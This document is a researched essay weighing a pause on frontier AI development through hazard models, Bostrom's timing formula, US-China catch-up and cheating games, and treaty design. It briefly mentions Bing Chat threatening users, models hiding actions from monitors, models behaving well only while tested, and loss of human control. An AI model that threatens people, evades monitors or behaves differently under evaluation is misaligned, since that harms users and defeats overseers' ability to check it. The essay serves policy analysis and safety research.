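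Some people think governments should wait for more evidence before regulating AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that new rules should wait until we understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued more narrowly that year for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies. Their caution is reasonable, because a rule based on a wrong guess can impose large costs and be hard to repeal.

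Casper and colleagues reply that demands for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it does not show that any particular AI rule would work.

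"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it strengthens the case for process rules that produce information. The paper lists 15 of these, including registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the United States had fully adopted only one, a national AI institute, by February 2025.

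*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends public transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. SB 53 follows this approach. So there is a good deal of agreement on reporting laws, even among people who disagree about stricter ones. The main objections are that paperwork is a burden and that disclosures could lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers already promise to do much of this work, and that a democracy should be free to act on what it learns.

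A pause is a substantive rule, so arguments for collecting evidence do not by themselves justify one. But waiting for evidence is useful only if it will arrive in time and be relevant to the decision. Some members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to fully automate AI research during 2027. If they are right, a two-year evaluation that began now would finish too late. Incident reports would also be of little help in estimating the effects of a pause, because no developer would have paused.

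### Which devices suit a pause?

We don't know whether a pause would work, but a randomised trial could destroy the effect that researchers want to measure. If a lottery paused three of six developers, the other three could still build a dangerous model, and customers and researchers would probably move to them. The comparison would then exaggerate how much a pause slows research and reveal almost nothing about the risk to the world. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest randomising whole industries when companies affect one another in this way, but there is only one frontier AI industry, so there would be no comparison group.

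Ending a pause at different times for different developers, in an order drawn by lot, would also create a comparison, but the developers drawn first would get a head start. Developers might then prepare to race as soon as their turn came.

Random audits suit a pause much better, because every developer stays under it. Suppose a pause covers 60 data centres. Inspectors could make surprise visits to a random 30 and monitor the others remotely, through electricity use and computing records. At the end, they would examine all 60 in full to see how many violations each method had missed. The results would show which kind of enforcement to rely on in a longer pause or an international agreement, though they would not measure the effect of the pause on the risk of catastrophe.

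Waiting periods leave more room for experiment. Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a regulator could randomly assign each new model a waiting period of either 60 or 90 days, so every model would still have one. If six developers each produced four such models a year, researchers could use the 24 assignments to estimate how many more flaws testers find in the extra 30 days. A developer assigned 90 days might make a small change to its model and submit it as a new one to get another assignment, so the law would have to give the altered model the same waiting period as the original.

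## What do models say a pause would do to the risk?

No trial can show how a national pause would change the risk of catastrophe, so some researchers calculate the effect with a structural model. They write equations for how they think the main causes work, choose a value for each unknown quantity, and run the equations with and without the pause. This gives both potential outcomes, and confounding isn't a problem because the researchers decide whether the pause happens in the model. But the answer is only as accurate as the equations and the chosen values, and we have no past AI catastrophes to check them against.

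### From hazard to probability

The economist Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without a pause, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard in any month is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

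Gan measures state hazard, which comes from models in use, per month. Step hazard comes from training stronger models and is measured per unit of progress, so multiplying it by the speed of progress gives a monthly figure. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each 0.69 added to it halves both hazards.

Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then

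P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to H = 1.386. Halving the hazard would then lower H to 0.693 and the probability to 50 per cent, so when the risk is this high, the probability falls by less than half.

Gan assumes that stronger models are more dangerous and that progress speeds up as AI helps with the research, so about three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months.

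### Where the 40 per cent comes from

Suppose a developer pauses for 12 months at the start of this period and does its usual amount of safety research. In Gan's main scenario, each month of that research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Without a pause, H is 1.386, so the risk is 75 per cent.
2. Twelve months of research multiply all later hazard by 0.356, which leaves 0.493.
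3. Existing models stay in use during the pause, which adds 0.018.
4. The total is 0.511, so the risk is 40 per cent.

The 75 and 40 per cent are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan chose the figure of 8.3 per cent a month because it makes the calculation end at 40. If the second judgement had been 60 per cent instead of 40, the same equations would have given 3.6 per cent a month. The model therefore does not test whether 40 per cent is right, and its result is not evidence that a one-year pause would cut the risk by 35 percentage points.

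The 40 per cent was a judgement about a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, not about a pause. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause during which the developer's compute doesn't grow, but says that this is an assumption and that the scenario's numbers are not estimates.

What the model can do is show how the effect would depend on the design of the pause, and which unknown quantities matter most.

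### What developers do with the freed compute

Before the pause, the developer in Gan's scenario uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Gan compares two 12-month pauses, each starting at the best time for that kind of pause. If the developer moves the freed compute to safety research, the risk falls from 75 to 20 per cent. If it gives all its compute to customers, the risk falls only to 63 per cent.

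The gap comes from an assumption about how quickly safety knowledge grows:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ usual safety share)

If a pause leaves no compute for safety research, safety knowledge grows at a speed of 0.5, because developers still learn from the models that customers use. If safety research gets 55 per cent of compute, which is 11 times its usual share, the speed is 0.5 + 0.5 × √11, or about 2.16, more than four times as fast.

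Nobody has measured the numbers in this formula, and Gan offers them as illustrations. The gap between the two pauses would be smaller if safety research is held back more by a lack of good ideas or skilled researchers than by a lack of compute. Some safety research might also make models more capable. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute has this side effect, the benefit of the pause with safety research falls from 55 to 49 percentage points. A legislator can reasonably conclude that safety research should be funded during a pause, but not that funding it would lower the risk by another 43 points.

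### Early and late pauses

We can use Gan's formulas to compare a one-month pause at two different times, assuming the freed compute goes to safety research and the developer then continues along its original path. An early pause does better in this scenario because the models in use are still weak and almost all the danger is still to come.

| Start of a one-month pause | Hazard added while waiting | Later hazard removed |
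|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the period | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Month 17 of 18 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

A short pause stops being worthwhile after about month 16.7. By month 17, pausing means that the developer operates a dangerous model for an extra month, and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

An early pause lowers the risk in Gan's model even if safety research achieves nothing. Developers acquire more chips during the pause, so they progress faster afterwards and spend fewer months operating each dangerous AI model before reaching the next. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 later, which lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, and one in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

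This result assumes that step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how fast. Many people fear that speed does matter, because a burst of progress after a pause would leave too little time to notice problems. Gan accepts that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk. The equations cannot test the assumption about speed because it is built into them.

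### Ten versions of safety research

Gan repeats the comparison for ten versions of how safety research might work. Some versions set the productivity of research between a quarter and one and a half times its level in the main scenario. In others, research becomes more productive as models improve, half of the knowledge fails to carry over to stronger models, or danger continues after the end of the period. The risk without regulation is 75 per cent in every version. Every rule except the safety floor delays some milestone by 12 months.

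| Rule | Change in risk in the main scenario (points) | Range across ten versions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −70.9 to −15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | −54.8 | −67.8 to −20.8 |
| Safety floor | −29.1 | −43.7 to −7.4 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −16.7 to −6.4 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | −73.7 to +24.5 |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | −36.0 to +12.1 |

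Both pauses lower the risk in all ten versions, which is some support for them. But the ranges are not confidence intervals, because nobody knows how likely each version is and all ten share the same basic equation.

A ceiling on monthly risk can increase total risk. It slows development until the monthly hazard is low enough, which takes a long time if safety research is weak, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few. With the ceiling fixed at 4.9 per cent a month, development runs 25 months late if research is half as productive as in the main scenario, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive.

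Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk can even depend on what the modeller holds fixed. Suppose safety research is half as productive. If we keep the risk without regulation at 75 per cent, the ceiling raises it by 6.6 points. If we instead keep the underlying danger of the models fixed, the weaker research raises the risk without regulation to 93.5 per cent, and the ceiling lowers it by 5.4 points. A legislator who hears that a policy fails when safety research is weak should ask which comparison the modeller made.

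### How productive must safety research be?

Legislators may want to guarantee both that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. The second guarantee is meant to stop a rival from catching up. Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be to meet both, with productivity in the main scenario set to 1.

The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent for each. The argument has five steps:

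1. With no safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (At that rate, a catastrophe would happen within 11 days on average.)
2. To divide the hazard by 57, S must reach about 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57.
3. A developer that used all its compute for safety research would add 0.236 a month to S, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
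4. The developer has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the permitted delay of 12.
5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If productivity is lower than that, no policy can keep both guarantees.

This is a minimum, because a developer that used all its compute for safety could not build the final model. Gan describes a policy that works whenever productivity is at least 0.69. The developer does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its stock of chips has grown, development takes only an eighth of its compute, and it uses the rest for safety. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model doesn't show whether any policy would work.

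The two numbers are less precise than they look. If half the knowledge gained from early models does not protect later ones, the same policy requires a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69.

The policy also leaves customers without the developer's AI services for 30 months, so a legislature seems very unlikely to order it. Gan puts the loss at 13 per cent of the value of services over five years, but that share is small only because the model assumes that services grow very quickly. The loss is about 1.8 times the value of the services customers would have received in the first two years.

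Better evidence about safety research would reduce how much customers lose under the guarantees. If regulators could rule out a research productivity below 1, the developer could spend 7.5 months on safety research alone and then give customers 39 per cent of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of the value over five years, but they would still lose about half of the value in the first two years.

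If productivity is exactly 1, this cheaper policy leaves a risk of 8 per cent and the stricter policy leaves 2 per cent. Gan's headline comparison, between 8 and 75 per cent, uses two different productivities. The 8 per cent is for the stricter policy at a productivity of 0.69, while the 75 per cent assumes a productivity of 1.

When Gan doubles the period to 36 months, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, because there is more time for research. But customers' loss under the stricter policy rises to 43 per cent of five-year value.

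### If the starting risk is lower

Many forecasters put the risk far below 75 per cent. Gan reran the scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, and assumed that a pause would remove the same share of the cumulative hazard. The equation for P then gives these results for the simple 12-month pause:

| Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 |
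| 25% | 10% | 15 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 |

The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same only because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the starting risk. If the starting risk is 10 per cent, the ceiling is 0.0037 a month instead of 0.0492. Gan does not study what would happen if legislators kept the original ceiling, which would be much easier to meet.

A pause has less benefit when the starting risk is lower, but customers lose the same services whether that risk is 75 per cent or 5 per cent. So someone could accept every equation in the model and still reject a pause because they think the starting risk is low.

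### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Gan reports the risk and the cost to customers separately and does not weigh one against the other. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) combines benefits and harms by asking which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. This aim is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

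Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x would give them (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If people could expect only 60 more years with superintelligence, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

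Waiting is also an option, and safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower it to 18 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and losing an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which is a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so only a short wait is worthwhile.

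In general, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. The annual death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
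|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If safety improves very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths, while a few years are enough if it improves very quickly. Bostrom adds other considerations, which mostly change the length of the wait but leave the general pattern intact. For example, if people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the 8-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years. Delays get shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

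A more detailed version separates the time before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the time between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, and fast progress for about another year. In many cases, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, basing the length of the pause on their results is better still.

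### Early or late?

Bostrom's advice seems to contradict Gan's finding that early pauses are better, partly because they measure "early" from different starting points. Gan's period begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so a pause at its start could seem quite late to someone voting today.

Gan also tested the idea that later research is more productive. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, it is still best to start a pause immediately. If half of early knowledge fails to carry over, the best start moves only to month 2.1. If both are true, the best start moves to month 9.2, and a pause starting then lowers the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. In Gan's scenario, choosing the best month matters much less than how productive safety research is.

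The same is true of Bostrom's formula. Gan's figure of 8.3 per cent a month would remove 64 per cent of the hazard in a year. This translates only roughly into a 64 per cent annual fall in the risk of launching, but if we treat it that way, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay of about 1.4 years when the starting risk is 10 per cent and 3.4 years when it is 75 per cent. On these assumptions, even someone who cared only about the lifespans of people alive today would want to wait more than a year.

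Bostrom's formula leaves out most of the ways a pause could go wrong, but the paper lists 14. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there might be less oversight. A temporary pause could also become permanent. A fuller model should include these outcomes, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so we can't tell from the list whether pausing would do more harm than good.

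### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and abhorrent in the present circumstances. One objection is that the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom states this limitation clearly and leaves the wider question for later work, but Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for which analysis they publish first, since policymakers may act on it.

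Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being instead of their preferences. Häggström thinks most people would be appalled if someone offered them a chance to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom does discuss people who care about their relatives, and suggests that the wishes of those who want more time for their children roughly cancel out those of people who want faster progress for their parents. But this covers only relatives who are alive now, and leaves out anyone who, like Häggström, wants humanity to continue after them.

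The remaining objection is about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. This is a serious omission if anyone uses the calculation to set policy, because a longer expected life is a weak justification for imposing a gamble on people who have refused it.

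None of these objections is about how much a pause would change the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its value each year. A ten-year wait would lower it to about 18 per cent, and about 22 per cent of the people alive today would die in the meantime. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to launch at once. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept all these numbers and still choose to wait. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best on such a view if they reduce the risk of extinction.

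It helps to separate disagreements of this kind from those that evidence could settle:

| Question | Kind | Why it matters for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a month of safety research lower later hazard? | Causal | It determines most of the benefit |
| Does knowledge from today's models protect against stronger ones? | Causal | If not, an early pause is worth less |
| Is rapid progress after a pause more dangerous than steady progress? | Causal | If so, a pause could add risk when it ends |
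| Could medicine extend lives greatly without superintelligence? | Causal | If so, waiting costs people alive today much less |
| How much do future generations count? | Value | The more they count, the longer a delay is worth accepting |
| Who has to agree to the gamble? | Value | A lack of consent could rule out a launch that raises life expectancy |
| How much are lost AI services worth? | Value | It determines what reduction in risk would justify a pause |

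### Measuring the productivity of safety research

Gan concludes that it would be most useful to measure how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe and how well the resulting knowledge carries over to stronger models. Researchers can't observe that hazard directly, but they could measure something similar on a smaller scale.

For example, they could list several hundred ways in which a current model misbehaves in tests, such as hiding its actions from a monitor. They would work on a random half of these for six months and leave the rest alone. If the work removed failures at Gan's rate of 8.3 per cent a month, the half they worked on would end up with 40 per cent fewer failures than the other half. With a productivity of 0.69 it would have 30 per cent fewer, and with 0.57 it would have 26 per cent fewer.

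To distinguish the last two results reliably, the researchers would need roughly 5,000 failures in the half they left alone, if the failures were independent. Automated tests could produce that many. But fixing one kind of misbehaviour might also reduce others, which would make the research look less productive than it was.

Researchers should then apply the same fixes to the next, stronger model and repeat the tests. If the 40 per cent reduction held, that would support Gan's assumption that early knowledge keeps its value. If it shrank to 10 per cent, an early pause would be worth much less than the main scenario implies. Developers could also give some teams more compute than others to check the formula for the speed of learning, since that formula accounts for most of the gap between the two kinds of pause.

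The hardest part would be linking these tests to catastrophe. A method might remove 40 per cent of the failures that testers know how to find and do nothing about a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Methods that fail on simple problems will probably fail on harder ones, so the tests could give strong evidence that safety research is unproductive, but they would give weaker evidence that it is productive. The guarantees in Gan's model depend on this weaker evidence, because regulators have to rule out low productivity. An average estimate of 1 would not be enough if the true value could easily be 0.5.

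## How do rivals change the effect of a pause?

The models of a pause described so far leave out rivals. Congress can stop development in the United States, but the risk of a global catastrophe also depends on whether China pauses, and an American pause might change what China does. Because of these spillovers, a legislator has to compare four potential outcomes instead of two.

### Four outcomes instead of two

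Suppose these are the risks of catastrophe for each combination of choices. The numbers are invented:

| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 8% | 24% |
| United States continues | 17% | 20% |

If China pauses, an American pause lowers the risk from 17 to 8 per cent. If China continues, the same pause raises the risk from 20 to 24 per cent, perhaps because a less careful developer takes the lead.

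Congress chooses the row but not the column. Suppose China will continue unless the United States pauses, and would copy an American pause with probability q. The effect of the American pause, in percentage points, is then

8q + 24(1 − q) − 20 = 4 − 16q

The pause lowers the risk only if q is above 25 per cent. If q is 50 per cent, it lowers the risk by 4 points, because pausing alone adds 4 points and the chance that China follows removes 8. Two legislators who agree on every number in the table could therefore disagree about whether a pause would make the world safer, because they estimate q differently.

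The probability q has to be causal too. After a serious incident, both countries might pause for the same reason, so seeing them pause together would not show that one had persuaded the other.

### Copying, relocating and saving up chips

Amodei argues that companies copy each other's safety practices. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei is an interested party, and most such practices burden a company far less than stopping development would. Lifland hopes that a pause would show China that the United States is serious. Cooperation between the two governments is modest so far, although Amodei, in his November essay, welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

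Developers could also move their research abroad. Suppose American developers do 80 of the world's 100 units of capability research. If a pause stopped all the American research, 20 units would remain. If a quarter of it moved to countries without a pause instead, 40 would remain, possibly under weaker supervision. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), even the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A short pause would therefore mainly push research into data centres that already exist abroad.

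Chips that developers acquire during a pause can speed up research afterwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival to the single-developer model, in which the extra compute doubles the speed of research after a 12-month pause. Development that would have taken 18 months would then take about 11, so the pause would delay completion by only about 5 months. After a 36-month pause, the same development would take 3.6 months. This assumes companies keep buying chips at the same rate, but they might buy fewer if they could not use them for research.

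### How large is the American lead?

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

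The lead can look much smaller when it is measured by performance. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. These percentages do not measure how long a rival would need to catch up. If two models score 93 and 90 on a test, the weaker one's developer might need two weeks or most of a year to gain three points.

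In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question for a pause is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. During an American pause, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from, but they could continue their own research and build on published models. According to Epoch AI, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed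 the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model, a follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from the leader). Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped.

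For a simplified example, suppose the follower is 30 points behind. Each month it gains 1 point from its own research and 2/15 of the remaining gap from diffusion, which is 4 points at first. If it kept gaining 5 points a month, it would catch up in six months. Because diffusion fades, it takes twice as long:

time to catch up = (1 ÷ share closed each month) × ln(1 + diffusion ÷ own research)

= 7.5 × ln(1 + 4) ≈ 12 months

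Gan's main scenario also gives 12 months, but that figure is an input taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to match it, which implies that diffusion initially provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If diffusion provided 41 per cent, and the follower's own research made up the difference, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. With no diffusion, it would take 6 months.

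The crackdown on distillation offers a partial test. If the 81 per cent figure is right for China and the crackdown halves diffusion, Chinese progress should slow by about 40 per cent at first. But export controls could also slow progress, so a slowdown would not show how much the crackdown contributed.

Better security could make a longer pause possible. In Gan's model, halving diffusion increases the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter increases it to 13.5 months.

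### From catch-up time to risk

Gan's main scenario gives these global risks for 12-month pauses in which safety research continues:

| | Follower pauses | Follower continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 27% | 29% |
| Leader continues | 75–80% | 80% |

Gan does not calculate the bottom-left figure, but it must lie in this range because the leader alone poses a 75 per cent risk. The leader's pause lowers the risk by about 50 percentage points whatever the follower does, while the follower's pause makes little difference. An agreement is still valuable because it allows a longer pause. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, whereas a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7 per cent.

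These results depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other, for example through some defensive action. If each country's development remains dangerous until that country finishes, the risk is 99 per cent when both race and 94 per cent when only the leader pauses, so the effect of the leader's pause shrinks from 51 percentage points to 5. Even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

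When only the leader pauses, sharing safety research reduces the risk from 94 to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

A rule that makes one country's AI safer can make the world more dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, a ceiling on monthly risk and a lag on research models both lower the leader's risk, but when a rival is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent and the lag raises it to 87. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when its models are already dangerous, which gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous ones.

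### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Suppose both countries agree to pause but the follower secretly continues. The later the pause starts, the more chips the follower has, so the sooner it catches up. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

Gan analyses the decision to cheat as a game. Each country values a joint pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2, a race at 1.0 and waiting while the other advances at 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both are back in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches

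(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent

As the time to catch up shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to keep the chance at 32 per cent. Their cost eventually uses up the benefit of the agreement:

| Months since the pause began | Months for a secret programme to catch up | Value of the agreement after inspection costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
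| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections. The agreement can last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it cannot start if they cost twice as much. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because a safer joint pause is worth more to each of them.

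The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, but the date of 18.9 months depends on the assumed payoffs. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and for control of AI. The game also uses much lower risks than the main scenario. When Gan uses that scenario's risks instead, the countries can sustain an agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to resume development. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding a race is worth less.

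An agreement that also limited the number of chips would slow this process. In the main example, if compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

### How an agreement ends

Finke examines what should end an agreement among NATO members and China to limit the compute used to train AI models. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set time limits or let countries withdraw.

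A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare for a burst of work afterwards. Ending the agreement when AI-related incidents stop would give anyone who wanted to prolong it a reason to cause another. Finke thinks progress in safety and preparedness is the most accurate condition for ending it, but governments may not agree on how much progress is enough.

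Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to compete. The notice period matches the shortest construction time for a data centre.

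Five years is much longer than the agreement in Gan's main example can last. By about month 32, a secret programme could catch up in roughly four months, which is as long as the notice period, so a country could cheat instead of giving notice.

Finke's history also gives reasons to expect countries to leave agreements early. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003. A forecast of a five-year agreement's effects should allow for the chance that it ends sooner.

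### When companies can slow down without a law

Companies in the same country also worry that a rival will keep going if they slow down. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. Safety advances at a fixed speed that is slower than the firms' maximum. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. If either firm's do, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

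Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 30 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each loses 15 points of annual profit growth from its own slowdown and regains 5 from its rival's, a net loss of 10 points. A firm that slows alone loses the full 15 points because its rival does not slow down.

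These costs determine which kinds of behaviour can be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing only its own behaviour. If the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the results are:

| Hazard of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing at the speed of safety |
| 10–15% a year | Either racing or pacing |
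| Above 15% a year | Pacing, but not a race at every stage |

In the first case, racing is the only equilibrium for firms that start level with safety and put little enough weight on distant profits. Even at higher hazards, firms that are already far ahead of safety may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

In the model, the lasting effects of a temporary pause could vary greatly with the level of hazard. If the hazard is in the middle range, a pause might move both firms from racing to pacing, and neither would then gain by speeding up alone. If the hazard is low, they would race again once the pause ended. If it is high, they might already be pacing without a law, so a law would add less.

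The ranges depend on the assumption that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about harm to others, they would pace at lower hazards.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm in this example can hide its internal models for a year, it can develop at full speed and gain a lead of half a year's full-speed progress before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing is an equilibrium only if rivals can respond soon enough. Outside evaluators who reveal internal progress could therefore help companies slow down even without a legal speed limit.

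### Regulating only part of the supply chain

A safety rule can also backfire when it covers only some of the companies that contribute to a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a theoretical model with two companies. A creator builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The creator sets the AI model's initial safety level, and the specialist can then raise it. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

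The next table uses the paper's numerical example. Revenue equals the final level of safety, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the two companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required by law | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
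| 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the creator invests in safety because the specialist would not make up for the missing investment. Once the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the creator can invest nothing in safety and still receive half the revenue from a fairly safe product. The specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without regulation.

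The damage can be larger. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety to that minimum. For example, a minimum of 0.4 would lower safety by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4. A minimum slightly above 0.5 would raise safety.

Rules on both companies can help both because, without them, each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue, so each adds less than would be best for the two together. If they promised each other to add more, the specialist would profit by breaking its promise after the creator had done its part, but a law makes both promises credible.

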